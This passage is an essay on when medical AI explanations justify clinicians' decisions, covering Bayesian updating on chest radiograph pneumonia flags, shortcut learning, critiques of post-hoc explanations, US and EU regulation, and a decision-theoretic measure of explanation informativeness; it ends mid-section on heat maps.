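# Model explanations as justifications: informativeness, similar cases and how clinicians use precedent

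## What a prediction tells a clinician and what it leaves out

A supervised model is a computer program that learns from past cases, each labelled with the correct answer, to predict the answer for a new case. Hospitals use such models for tasks such as reading chest radiographs, and the doctor who receives a prediction has to decide whether to act on it. Machine learning researchers have built many methods for explaining predictions, where an explanation is anything shown with a prediction to indicate how it arose or what supports it. Engineers use explanations to find faults in their models, but a doctor treating a patient wants a justification, which is a reason to believe the prediction or to act on it. How much she needs one depends on how much she can learn from the prediction alone, which is a fair amount.

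### Learning from labelled cases

A model that reads chest radiographs is trained on images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia", often supplied by a radiologist. The model turns each image into a number through a long series of calculations that use adjustable values called parameters, commonly millions of them. At first the outputs are useless. The training procedure compares each output with the label, adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many times over the whole collection, without anyone writing a rule for what pneumonia looks like. Developers then measure performance on a test set of labelled cases kept out of training, because a model could do well on its training cases by memorising them.

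A model's output is usually a score between 0 and 1. A doctor can read it as a probability if the model is well calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 70% of patients who score 0.7 have the disease. Many products turn the score into a yes or a no. Basar, Seker and colleagues (2026), in *Default-threshold operating-point validation of a commercial chest radiograph AI system*, tested one such product, hChestXR, which flags a finding when the score reaches 0.50 and draws a box around the suspicious area. They had no access to the scores, so they could not check calibration. A user who sees only the flag cannot check it either, and cannot tell whether a radiograph scored 0.51 or 0.99.

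Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model does not flag. Among the 940 patients in Basar and colleagues' study, 172 had visible consolidation, which is lung tissue where fluid or other material has replaced the air, as happens in pneumonia. The product flagged 133 of them, a sensitivity of 77%, and correctly left 627 of the other 768 unflagged, a specificity of 82%. Lowering the threshold would miss fewer of the 172 but raise more false alarms among the 768, so a manufacturer who picks a threshold also picks the balance between these two errors.

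Slightly more than half of the product's consolidation flags (141 of 274) were false, even though its specificity was 82%. Patients without consolidation outnumbered those with it by more than four to one, so even a modest error rate among them produced many false flags. All 940 patients had also had a CT scan, so they were probably sicker than most people who get a chest radiograph, and the share of false flags would differ in other groups. *Diagnostic tests 4* (Deeks and Altman, 2004) explains that sensitivity and specificity describe how well the disease predicts the test result, while a clinician needs to know how well the result predicts the disease.

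### A breathless patient

In an invented case, a breathless patient comes to an emergency department. The clinician takes his history, listens to his chest and estimates that he has a 30% chance of pneumonia. A model with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75 then flags his radiograph for pneumonia. The model's only input is the radiograph, whereas the clinician knows how the illness began, what other diseases the patient has and how ill he looks.

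Her 30% is a sensible figure for such a patient. Baghdadi, Tripathi and colleagues (2023) report in *Developing a diagnosis calculator to estimate the probability of bacterial pneumonia* that doctors diagnose pneumonia in 10–12% of adults who come to an emergency department with an acute cough, and that the figure can exceed 60% when several vital signs are abnormal. They also point out that pneumonia has no definitive test, so a doctor always has to weigh several imperfect pieces of evidence, which here include the flag.

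To see how far the prediction should change the clinician's estimate, suppose 1,000 patients look the same to her as this one and 300 of them have pneumonia.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 255 | 175 | 430 |
| Not flagged | 45 | 525 | 570 |
| Total | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

Her patient is one of the 430 in the top row, of whom 255, or about 59%, have pneumonia. If the model had not flagged him, he would be one of the 570 in the row below, and his probability of pneumonia would be about 8%.

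The same sum has a shorter form. The likelihood ratio of a test result is the probability of that result in people with the disease divided by its probability in people without it. For a flag, that is sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, then requires only a multiplication, provided one works in odds (the probability that something is so, divided by the probability that it is not):

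- odds before the flag: 0.30 / 0.70 = 0.43
- likelihood ratio of the flag: 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4
- odds after the flag: 0.43 × 3.4 = 1.46
- probability after the flag: 1.46 / 2.46 = 0.59

A ratio of 1 would mean that the flag carries no information. According to Deeks and Altman, a ratio above 10 usually counts as strong evidence for a disease, so 3.4 is respectable but not strong. It is a little better than the 2.57 for an ordinary chest radiograph, a figure that *Accuracy of Practitioner Estimates of Probability of Diagnosis Before and After Testing* (Morgan, Pineles and colleagues, 2021) took from the literature.

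Their study also gives a reason to doubt that clinicians would start from 30%. They gave 553 primary care practitioners, about half of them still in residency, a written case of a feverish 35-year-old smoker with a productive cough and worsening breathlessness. The published evidence put her probability of pneumonia at 25–42% before a radiograph and 46–65% after a positive one. The practitioners' median answers were 80% and 95%, so most of the error was present before any test result. If the clinician in the invented case had started from 80%, the same flag would have raised her estimate to 93%, and the absence of a flag would still have left it at 44%. The arithmetic shows how an ideal reader would use the flag, but real readers may misjudge the probability before they see it.

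### When the flag repeats what she already knows

Multiplying the odds in this way assumes that the clinician's findings and the flag are independent given the disease. Among patients with pneumonia, the model must flag those with alarming examinations no more often than those with mild ones, and the same must hold among patients without it. This is roughly believable in the invented case, because the clinician examined the patient and the model used the image. It is probably not exactly true, since a large patch of diseased lung would tend to make more noise in a stethoscope and cast a bigger shadow on the film.

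The assumption fails badly if she looked at the radiograph first. Suppose her 30% already took into account a shadow at the base of the right lung, and the model flags radiographs exactly when such a shadow is present. The flag then adds nothing, and the right answer is still 30%. If she multiplies anyway, she gets 59% because she has counted the shadow twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* and work out its consequences mathematically. Extra information never makes an ideal reader do worse on average, because she can ignore it, but a reader who counts shared evidence twice can do worse even when the model's output is informative by itself.

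*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides experimental evidence that trained people make this mistake. The experiment varied what professional radiologists could see. Contextual information that the model lacked improved their performance, but the model's predictions did not, on average. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of what they already knew. To avoid that, a clinician would need some idea of what the model's output is based on, which a bare flag doesn't provide.

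### Which patients the model gets wrong

Even a clinician who did all of this perfectly could not tell from a flag alone whether it was correct. The top row of the table includes 175 patients without pneumonia and 255 with it, and their flags look exactly the same to her. The sensitivity of 0.85 and the specificity of 0.75 are averages over a test set, but she is treating one man, who may be the sort of patient on whom the model tends to fail.

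Such patients do come in clusters. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* (Ardalı Düzgün, Taşçı and colleagues, 2026) compared two commercial products, neither of which received clinical information about the patients. It reported separate results for standard radiographs and for those from portable machines, which staff wheel to the bedside when a patient is too ill to move. For airspace disease, a category that includes consolidation, fluid and collapsed lung, one product's specificity was 94.8% on standard films and 82.1% on portable ones. The other's fell from 94.4% to 86.1%. The first product's false alarms were therefore more than three times as common on portable films, and if sensitivity stayed the same, a flag on a portable film carried less than a third of the weight as evidence of disease.

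Accuracy can also differ between hospitals. Across the four hospitals in Basar and colleagues' study, specificity for consolidation ranged from 73% to 92%. Sensitivity ranged from 43% to 86%, but one hospital had only 14 positive cases, and the differences in sensitivity could be due to chance.

If the breathless patient was too ill to stand and had a portable film, and the model's specificity on such films is 0.60, the likelihood ratio falls to 2.1 and the probability after the flag to about 48%. The clinician can make this correction if someone has measured that specificity and told her. She is much less likely to have a figure for patients with old lung scarring, or for patients with scarring and heart failure who had a portable film, because each added detail leaves fewer matching test cases to count.

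### Lipton's account of the demand for interpretability

In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) argued that people ask for interpretations when there is a mismatch between performance on a test set, which is the formal goal of training, and the consequences of using the model in the real world. The usual scores for a supervised model can be computed from its predictions and the correct labels alone. If people with a stake in the model still ask for an interpretation, they presumably want something that those scores miss.

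Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that predicted which pneumonia patients would die. It rated patients with asthma as lower risk, which was accurate in the records because doctors treated those patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. If a hospital had used the scores to decide who needed urgent care, it would have given asthmatics less of it, and the prediction would have stopped being true. Measuring accuracy on test cases from the same records could not have exposed the problem.

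Lipton points out that a user's trust in a model may depend on "for which examples it is right" as well as on how well it performs overall. If only overall performance mattered, a sufficiently accurate model would deserve trust without being interpretable. But doctors have a reason to keep watch over a model that errs on patients they would have judged correctly, whereas deferring to it does no extra harm if it errs only on patients they would have misjudged anyway.

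Ordinary measurement can supply some of what the clinician lacks, so an explanation isn't always the remedy. Somebody can measure specificity on portable films, for example, and Lipton lists richer performance metrics among the ways to narrow the mismatch. The case for explanations is stronger where such measurements can't settle a question about a particular patient and film, and where she needs to know whether the flag is based on something she has already taken into account.

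Lipton found that people used "interpretability" to mean at least two things, transparency and post-hoc explanation. Transparency means understanding how the whole model, its parts or its training algorithm works. A post-hoc explanation is information that someone extracts from a model after training, and it may be useful without revealing the mechanism. Human experts give post-hoc explanations. A consultant can say why she suspects pneumonia, and her colleagues learn something from it, though none of them could describe what her brain did. Lipton warned that the division is not absolute, because some post-hoc techniques try to work out which of a model's parameters matter, which is a question about mechanism.

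For the flagged radiograph, a justification could take three forms. The first is an account of how the model reached its output, such as a map of the regions of the film that most affected the score. The second is either a prototype, which is a case or part of a case that the model uses as a typical instance of pneumonia, or an example that a developer has constructed for comparison, such as a version of the patient's film altered just enough that the model would not flag it. The third is a precedent, a real past patient with a known outcome whose film resembles this one. The precedent is offered as a reason to judge the current patient the same way, much as doctors already cite case studies to support a treatment plan.

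## The argument that a model should justify its outputs

When a clinician asks why a model flagged her patient's film, she may want to know what caused the output, whether the patient really has pneumonia, or whether she should treat him for it. Between doctors, one answer often covers all three. A consultant who says "because there's a shadow at the right base" is usually reporting what made her think of pneumonia and giving her colleague a reason to think of it too. With software, what caused the output may not be a good reason to believe it, and the argument for justification is easier to judge with a case where that happens.

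### A flag caused by a scanner mark

Suppose a hospital's portable X-ray machine prints a small mark in the corner of every film. Staff use that machine for the sickest patients, who have pneumonia more often than others do, so marked films in the training data were more often labelled "pneumonia". The model learned to give marked films a high score because doing so reduced its error in training. The breathless patient was too ill to stand, so his film has the mark, and the model flags it.

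The hospital also runs a second program, which writes a short reason with every flag. For this patient, it writes that the lower right lung contains a dense area with air-filled airways visible inside, which suggests consolidation. A radiologist would accept that as a sound reason to suspect pneumonia.

The mark caused the flag, but it is a poor reason to believe that the patient has pneumonia. At most it indicates that he was too ill to stand, which the clinician already knew. The sentence about the lung played no part in producing the flag, but if the dense area it describes is there, that area is a good reason to believe the prediction, and the clinician can check the film for it.

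Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, distinguish between explaining why a reasoner reached a judgment and explaining why the judgment is a good one. They call only the second a justification, and they complain that researchers who build explanation methods rarely make the distinction and mostly pursue the first. In the scanner case, a perfectly accurate explanation of what caused the model's output would not justify that output, although it would be very useful to the engineer who has to repair the model.

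A true sentence about the lung could still mislead the clinician about the model. If she takes it as a description of how the model works, she will expect the model to pick up dense areas on other films. Her next patient may have the same shadow on a film from a different machine. Because that film lacks the mark the model relies on, the model will not flag it, and she may wrongly take the missing flag as reassurance.

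Researchers have built programs much like the second one. Lipton described a system in which one model chose actions and another, trained on human players' explanations, put the strategy into words. He warned that such explanations may not describe the decisions faithfully, however plausible they appear. Codella, Hind and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Meaningful Explanations*, took this route deliberately. They proposed collecting explanations from the people who will use a model and adding them to the training cases, so that the model learns to predict both the label and the explanation. They aimed to reproduce a human user's reasoning, not to probe the model's. In one test, on photographs of skin lesions, each "explanation" was one of 47 groups into which a non-expert had sorted the images.

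Codella and colleagues write the goal as a formula, where *x* is the input, *y* the label and *e* the explanation:

p(y, e | x) = p(y | x) × p(e | y, x)

The last term is the probability of an explanation given both the input and the label. If the label is wrong, the best-fitting explanation is therefore likely to be the one an expert would have given if the label had been right. A program that optimizes for this probability can produce good justifications for its correct predictions and equally professional ones for its mistakes.

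### From believing to acting

A good reason to believe a prediction may not be a good reason to act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, give the example of an algorithm's diagnosis that justifies a clinician in believing that a patient has cancer but does not by itself justify giving chemotherapy. Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis, a life-threatening infection, in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics immediately, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups accept the prediction and would say that they are putting safety first.

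The same thing happens with the breathless patient. Suppose the clinician thinks that leaving a pneumonia untreated is four times as bad as giving antibiotics to someone who doesn't need them. Treating is then the better choice whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1/(1 + 4), or 20%. Her own estimate was 30%, so she would have treated him anyway. The flag raises her estimate to 59%, which gives her reason to be more confident but not to act differently. If she had thought the two errors equally bad, the threshold would have been 50% and the flag would have changed her decision.

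Software can also hide a choice of this kind. Véliz and colleagues point out that a program recommending a course of chemotherapy may contain judgments about how much pain is worth bearing for a longer life, and that doctors and patients can't question those judgments if they can't see them. The manufacturer's threshold for a pneumonia flag is a small judgment of the same kind.

### The argument in four steps

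With these distinctions in place, the case for asking a model to justify its outputs runs as follows.

1. The clinician answers for the decision and has information that the model lacks.
2. A bare output does not show her when that information should override it.
3. Reasons supplied with the output do show her.
4. So the model should supply reasons.

The argument assumes that a clinician makes the decision, so it does not cover software that diagnoses or treats on its own. In a 2025 review of the published arguments, Blackman found a compelling case against black boxes (models whose workings people cannot follow) that act autonomously, but no compelling general case against medical AI that lacks explanations.

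Some writers doubt that a clinician can answer for an output that she can't explain, and say that nobody is properly responsible if the model errs. Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors already answer for their use of MRI scanners, which many of them could not fully explain. This is a fair reply, but if a clinician can be responsible for acting on a scan without understanding the scanner, then responsibility alone doesn't entitle her to reasons from a model. The argument that a model should justify its outputs must therefore rest mainly on the clinician having information that the model lacks.

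That difference in information could shrink. The pneumonia model uses only the radiograph, but its developers could build another that also uses the notes, blood results and temperature chart. The difference is unlikely to disappear, though, because the clinician would still know how the patient looked when he came in, what his wife mentioned at the bedside and whether he would agree to stay overnight. She might use this information badly, as the practitioners in Morgan and colleagues' study did when they greatly overestimated the probability of pneumonia. But the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study performed better with contextual information that the model lacked, which is some evidence that clinicians' knowledge is worth combining with the model's output.

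### Whether proven accuracy is enough

Medicine already relies on many things nobody fully understands. The philosopher Alex London, whom Hatherley and colleagues set out to answer, points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and that it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. Patients care more that a treatment works than that their doctor knows why. London applies the same standard to models. A hospital that chooses a less accurate model because people can understand it will miss diagnoses the other model would have caught. He regards a blanket preference for simpler models as "simply a lethal prejudice" unless someone can show that patients gain enough in return.

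If London is right, the clinician needs the model's sensitivity and specificity from a good study in a hospital like hers, not a reason for each flag. Durán and Jongsma pair this view with a theory of knowledge called computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing a result if the process that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Developers gather evidence of reliability by comparing outputs with known solutions and experimental data, and by testing whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model. A history of successful and failed uses also counts as evidence, as does expert judgment. In a later chapter, *Beyond transparency*, Durán calls this theory externalist, meaning that the justification comes from outside the algorithm and does not depend on anyone inspecting its mechanism.

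Durán and Jongsma also doubt that inspection achieves as much as its supporters hope. Suppose that a second algorithm produces a coloured map to explain the first. The clinician has no better view into the second algorithm than she had into the first, so she has moved her trust from one opaque program to another. (They are not entirely consistent about this. Véliz and colleagues noticed that elsewhere in the article they call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing that a black box is reliable.)

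Reliabilism seems right about what justifies belief when there is no other information. If 59% of flagged patients like this one have pneumonia, a clinician is justified in being 59% confident, even without an account of the mechanism. But the second step of the argument is about a clinician who has other information and wants to know whether it should change her mind. A reliability figure describes a group, and there are far too few test cases to calculate one for a group of patients just like hers.

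The comparison with aspirin also has weak points. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas a test set measures whether a model's outputs match the labels. The clinician who sees those outputs may ignore a correct flag or act on a wrong one. Hatherley and colleagues quote the philosopher Thomas Grote, who argues that we cannot infer better patient outcomes from better diagnostic accuracy alone. The equivalent of a drug trial would compare patients whose clinicians had the model with patients whose clinicians did not. If such trials showed that patients did just as well when clinicians saw flags without reasons, the argument for giving reasons would lose most of its practical force.

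Reliability can also fade. Véliz and colleagues imagine an algorithm that judges the severity of cancers, and a postcode where a toxic factory causes severe ones. When a scan is doubtful, the algorithm gives patients from that postcode the more serious diagnosis, and at first this is correct. After the factory closes five years later, the algorithm may be overdiagnosing people who live there. The mistake is hard to spot because a patient who recovers from an unnecessary operation looks like a success, and Véliz and colleagues think that only a randomised trial would expose it. Aspirin, by contrast, works by the same mechanism from year to year. The model that depends on the scanner mark has the same weakness as the cancer algorithm. If the hospital bought a new portable machine without the mark, the model would begin to miss cases it used to flag, although the patients had not changed. An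 accurate account of the cause would have helped the hospital know which change to watch for, even though it justified none of the flags.

### When a less accurate model might serve patients better

Hatherley and colleagues argue that a less accurate but interpretable model, one simple enough for its users to follow, can sometimes do patients more good than a more accurate black box, because the benefit of any model depends on how clinicians use it. Experts in a task are especially inclined to reject an algorithm's advice, particularly when they have seen it make a mistake or find it opaque, and they may keep rejecting it even when following it would give better results.

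A hypothetical example shows how the claim could be true. Suppose that, out of 1,000 patients, clinicians working alone diagnose 800 correctly, a black box 900 and an interpretable model 870. Suppose also that clinicians follow the black box for 40% of patients and the interpretable model for 90%, and, for simplicity, that these patients are a random selection in each case.

| | Model alone | How often clinicians follow it | Clinicians with the model |
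|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 900 | 40% | 840 |
| Interpretable model | 870 | 90% | 863 |

Clinicians gain 40 of a possible 100 correct diagnoses with the black box, and 63 of a possible 70 (90%) with the interpretable model. On these figures, the interpretable model does better whenever clinicians follow it at least one and a half times as often as the black box. If they followed both equally often, the black box would do better, as London would expect.

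The dispute depends heavily on how clinicians behave, and Hatherley and colleagues' evidence on this is suggestive but not decisive. They cite interviews in which some pathologists wanted an AI system to be as accurate as possible, while others wanted it only to point out suspicious areas that they would then examine themselves. They also report that members of two citizens' juries cared less about interpretability in health care than in other settings, which is some evidence against the view that patients demand it. Their case rests on reasons why greater accuracy might not benefit patients, not on a trial in which patients did better with the less accurate model.

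They add that a widespread preference for interpretable models gives designers a reason to build them even if the preference is a prejudice, since clinicians may not use anything else. Lipton had warned that the short-term aim of winning doctors' trust with transparent models may conflict with the longer-term aim of better health care if it means giving up predictive power to satisfy an institution's bias against new methods. Training or experience might also overcome the bias, in which case a hospital that had settled for the weaker model would have given up predictive power unnecessarily.

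Interpretable models may not have to sacrifice accuracy. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues cite, argues that they often match black boxes, particularly on data with meaningful variables such as age or blood pressure. Radiographs are harder because their raw variables are pixels, though Rudin and a co-author point to several image models that gained some interpretability without a significant loss of accuracy.

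The two sides' objections are compatible. London objects to a blanket preference for simpler models without assurance of a compensating benefit, and Hatherley and colleagues object to a blanket preference for accuracy. Someone who accepted both would choose a model for each task separately and would want to see how clinicians performed with each one.

### Reasons that reassure without warrant

The third step, that reasons show the clinician when to override an output, is the most vulnerable. Babic, Gerke and colleagues attacked it in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They criticise the common method of using a black box to make predictions and training a second, simpler algorithm to imitate it. They don't object to interpretable models, where the explanation is the same function that produced the output. The imitator learns from the black box's outputs rather than the patients'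 true diagnoses, and it can't match those outputs perfectly, or the black box would be unnecessary. The reason it gives the user may therefore not be the actual reason for the prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", a false impression of understanding the model better than before. They add that changing a few pixels of an image may produce a very different explanation, which even an expert might be unable to account for.

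Users can make matters worse by turning fragments into a story. Medicine has a long record of plausible explanations that were false. Surgeons once treated breast cancer by removing the whole breast and the muscle beneath it, on the theory that taking more tissue would prevent recurrence, but trials eventually showed that less drastic operations worked just as well. A clinician who reads a fluent account of a dense area in the lung risks making the same mistake on a smaller scale. In the invented hospital, the second program writes such an account for all 430 flagged patients in every 1,000, including the 175 who don't have pneumonia, so the presence of an account can't help her tell which patients have it.

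*In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that critics expect too much of these explanations. An approximate explanation can still give users a working understanding of a black-box model, make clinicians and AI more accurate as a team, and help clinicians justify decisions based partly on AI. People's explanations of their own decisions are often approximate too, and colleagues still find them useful.

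The scanner example suggests a further reply to Babic and colleagues, whose main complaint is that the reasons don't describe the mechanism. A statement about the lung can be useful without describing the mechanism, because it makes a claim about the patient that the clinician can check against the film. If she looks for the dense area and finds clear lung, she has learned something she could not have learned from the flag alone. This kind of checking is Codella and colleagues' standard for an explanation, which should ideally let a person determine independently whether the output is correct. A map that only highlights a region may not meet that standard. Hatherley and colleagues consider a breast scan on which software has highlighted the features that most influenced a "high risk" classification. They observe that the highlighting gives a physician who disagrees with the classification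 little reason to accept it.

So the third step needs a qualification. Reasons can show the clinician when to override an output if she can check them and they tend to fail her checks when the output is wrong. She still has to do the checking, and Babic and colleagues' worry about overconfidence applies to a clinician who reads a good reason and doesn't look at the film. Only experiments on clinicians can show how often that happens.

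The conclusion also needs a qualification, because a model might supply useful reasons and still not be the best choice. Requiring explanations from every model could exclude complex models that read images best. Babic and colleagues would rather have regulators require clinical trials for higher-risk devices, and would let clinicians explore a model by changing the inputs and seeing how the output changes. They accept that some decisions call for an interpretable model from the outset. If software rationed dialysis machines, patients would have a claim to know the rules in advance, even if this made the model somewhat less accurate. For software that detects abnormal heart rhythms, they would choose the more accurate model.

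### What US law requires

US law contains something close to the four-step argument, although it does not apply to the software in the invented case. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some decision-support software from the legal definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, interprets that exclusion. Software must meet four criteria to qualify. According to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), one is that the maker must intend a health professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the software's recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on those recommendations when she diagnoses or treats an individual patient.

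The pneumonia model fails a different criterion. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), software intended to analyse a medical image cannot qualify for the exclusion. The model is therefore a device whether or not it gives reasons. A program that estimated the same patient's risk from his age, symptoms and medical history could qualify if it let the clinician review the basis of its advice.

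Software that meets all the criteria avoids device regulation, but makers can still sell software that conceals its basis if they sell it as a device. Babic and colleagues noted in 2021 that a substantial share of the AI devices on the US market used black-box models. Most had reached the market by showing substantial equivalence to a device already on sale, usually without a clinical trial. US law in effect accepts regulatory review in place of reasons, but that review has often not required the trials that make the comparison with drugs persuasive.

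The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, then replaced the new version on 29 January. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the agency issued the first revision without seeking public comment, and that the text never specifically mentions artificial intelligence. The revision is more lenient in one respect, since it more explicitly permits software that offers a single recommendation, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*.

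According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that, to make independent review possible, the software or its labelling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. All of this information is about the software in general. It would help a clinician judge whether the program suits patients like hers, which London would want her to know, but it would not explain why the program reached its conclusion about a particular patient.

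A page of reasons may be of little use to a clinician who must treat a breathless patient quickly. An article in the National Law Review reports that the FDA will consider how urgent the decision is and how automated the software is when it judges whether a professional can review the basis of a recommendation.

### What EU law requires

The EU rules on explanation give rights to the patient, not the clinician. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 15 gives people subject to such decisions a right to meaningful information about the logic involved. According to EU guidelines that Codella and colleagues quote, this should be a simple account of the rationale or criteria, and need not be a complex explanation of the algorithm.

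These articles rarely help a patient whose doctor has used AI. In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar (2026) explains that most clinical AI falls outside Article 22 because a clinician formally makes the decision. She calls this a paradox because the human oversight meant to protect patients may weaken their legal claim to an explanation. This oversight may also protect them less than the law assumes if the clinician has simply deferred to the software.

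Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people significantly affected by certain decisions a newer right to ask the organisation that used the AI system for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, so it is narrower than Ankolekar's reading of the Act as a legal basis for patients to ask about AI-driven medical recommendations in general. Medical device software normally counts as high-risk through the product-safety laws listed in Annex I, and that alone does not bring it under Article 86. Annex III does include systems for the triage of emergency patients, so Article 86 might apply to a hospital that used the pneumonia flag to decide which patients to see first, but probably not to one that used it only to help with diagnosis.

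Under the original timetable, Article 86 would have applied from 2 August 2026. An amending law has since moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Article 86 is in a separate chapter from those duties, so it is uncertain whether a patient could already invoke it or would have to wait until those duties apply.

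## Informativeness: what an explanation adds to a prediction

EU law requires an explanation to be clear and meaningful, but an explanation can be both without improving the clinician's decision. Lipton illustrates what is missing with a PhD student who asks her adviser which conference would best suit her paper. If the adviser only names one, the student can't combine the advice with her own knowledge, even if it is good, because she doesn't know what the adviser took into account. If the adviser also said that reviewers at that conference like long proofs, and the student had just found a gap in her main proof, she would sensibly choose a different conference.

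Lipton calls this benefit informativeness and gives the example of a diagnosis model that points to similar cases. He does not define the term exactly, but one can do so using decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty.

### A definition based on decisions

Suppose that we can put a number, called a utility, on how good each outcome is. The expected utility of a decision is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probability of each outcome, and the best decision is the one with the highest expected utility. The informativeness of an explanation is then:

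- the expected utility of the clinician's best decision given her own information, the prediction and the explanation,
- minus the expected utility of her best decision given only her own information and the prediction.

In symbols, let *h* be her own information, *f* the flag, *e* the explanation, *s* the patient's true state and *d* her decision:

informativeness = E[ max over d of E(u(d, s) | h, f, e) ] − E[ max over d of E(u(d, s) | h, f) ]

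Here u(d, s) is the utility of decision *d* for a patient in state *s*, and E means an average. The outer averages run over all the patients, flags and explanations she might see. An explanation can lead to a worse outcome for a particular patient, but the average gain in utility can't be negative for an ideal reader, who knows how often each explanation accompanies each true state and can always ignore one that doesn't help.

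Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, also value explanations by how much they could improve decisions. Lécué and Wu (2018), in *Semantic Explanations of Predictions*, instead define an informative explanation by its content, as a set of concepts drawn from training cases that share the predicted label and from others that don't. An explanation could meet that definition without improving anyone's decision.

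How informative an explanation is depends on the explanation and on what the reader already knows. Amin and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and a model each detect 70% of cases and raise a false alarm in 1% of healthy people. If only one of them is consulted, a positive finding raises the probability of disease to just 6.5%, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both findings are positive and their errors are independent, the probability is 83%. The model's output might therefore be very useful to a doctor who already suspects the disease, even if it is almost useless by itself.

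### What an explanation is worth for the breathless patient

The clinician estimated a 30% chance that the breathless patient had pneumonia, and the flag raised her estimate to 59%. For simplicity, suppose that treating a patient with pneumonia gains 1, treating a patient without it loses 1, and not treating a patient counts as 0. The clinician should then treat whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 50%.

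Suppose also that this is the model that learned to rely on the scanner mark. Researchers call such a mark a shortcut, a pattern that correlates with the label in the training data but isn't a sign of the disease. In a quarter of flags like this one, the explanation shows that the model relied on the mark. It would have flagged those patients whether or not they had pneumonia, so the flag is no evidence and their probability of pneumonia falls back to 30%. The other flags must then be better evidence than the average flag, so the probability for those patients is higher, about 69%.

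The table shows what happens to 1,000 flagged patients who all look the same to the clinician.

| | Patients | With pneumonia | Without pneumonia | Best decision | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 1,000 | 593 | 407 | Treat | 186 |
| Explanation shows reliance on the mark | 250 | 75 | 175 | Don't treat | 0 |
| Explanation shows no such reliance | 750 | 518 | 232 | Treat | 286 |

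Without explanations she treats everyone, for an average gain of 0.186 per patient. With them she treats only the 750, and the average rises to 0.286, so the explanation is worth 0.10 per flagged patient. This gain comes entirely from the 250 patients she no longer treats, 175 of whom avoid unnecessary antibiotics while 75 go without treatment they needed. An explanation that revealed the true diagnosis every time would be worth 0.407, so this one achieves about a quarter of the maximum.

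The same explanation would be worth nothing if it never changed her decision. Suppose she goes back to the earlier threshold of 20%, which counts a missed pneumonia as four times as bad as unnecessary treatment. Patients whose flags came from the mark still have a 30% probability of pneumonia, so she treats all 1,000 with or without explanations. On that scale, where treating a sick patient gains 4, her average gain is 1.965 either way. The explanation hasn't improved anyone's treatment, even though it exposed a serious fault and cut some patients' probability of pneumonia by almost half.

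The explanation's value also depends on her not already knowing about the shortcut. If the hospital warned its staff once that the model flags marked films regardless of what is in the lungs, she could discount those flags herself, because the mark is visible on the film. Explanations of individual flags would then add nothing on that point.

### How a real reader can lose

Amin and colleagues split the benefit of a model's output into its value to an ideal reader and a penalty for the ways a real reader misuses it. For several common ways of scoring errors, including squared error, they prove that the realised benefit equals the value minus the penalty. If the penalty is larger than the value, the reader would have done better without the output, and an explanation can do harm in the same way.

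Suppose the clinician reads about the scanner mark in a few explanations and begins to distrust the model altogether. She still rightly disregards the 250 flags that came from the mark, but she also dismisses some of the 750 sound flags, more or less at random. Each of those dismissals loses 0.38 on average. If she dismisses more than about 35% of the sound flags, she does worse than if she had never seen an explanation, even though every explanation was true.

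A randomised experiment can measure the net effect by showing explanations to some people and not to others. Guo, Ustun and Hullman call the difference the behavioural value of an explanation. They reanalysed two experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, and explanations raised their accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were favourable, and the effects ranged from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 1. Guo and colleagues point out that people were bad at spotting fake reviews on their own, which left plenty of room for improvement. In the product review experiment, most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's unaided judgments.

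A real reader may have overlooked something, so an explanation can also help her when it would be worthless to an ideal reader. A heat map could help mainly in this way.

### What a heat map and a past case can add

A heat map colours the parts of a film that most affected the model's score. A program computes it from the model and an image that the clinician can already see. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from a model's input and prediction can't improve the decisions of an ideal reader who has both, because a calculation can rearrange or discard information but can't add any.

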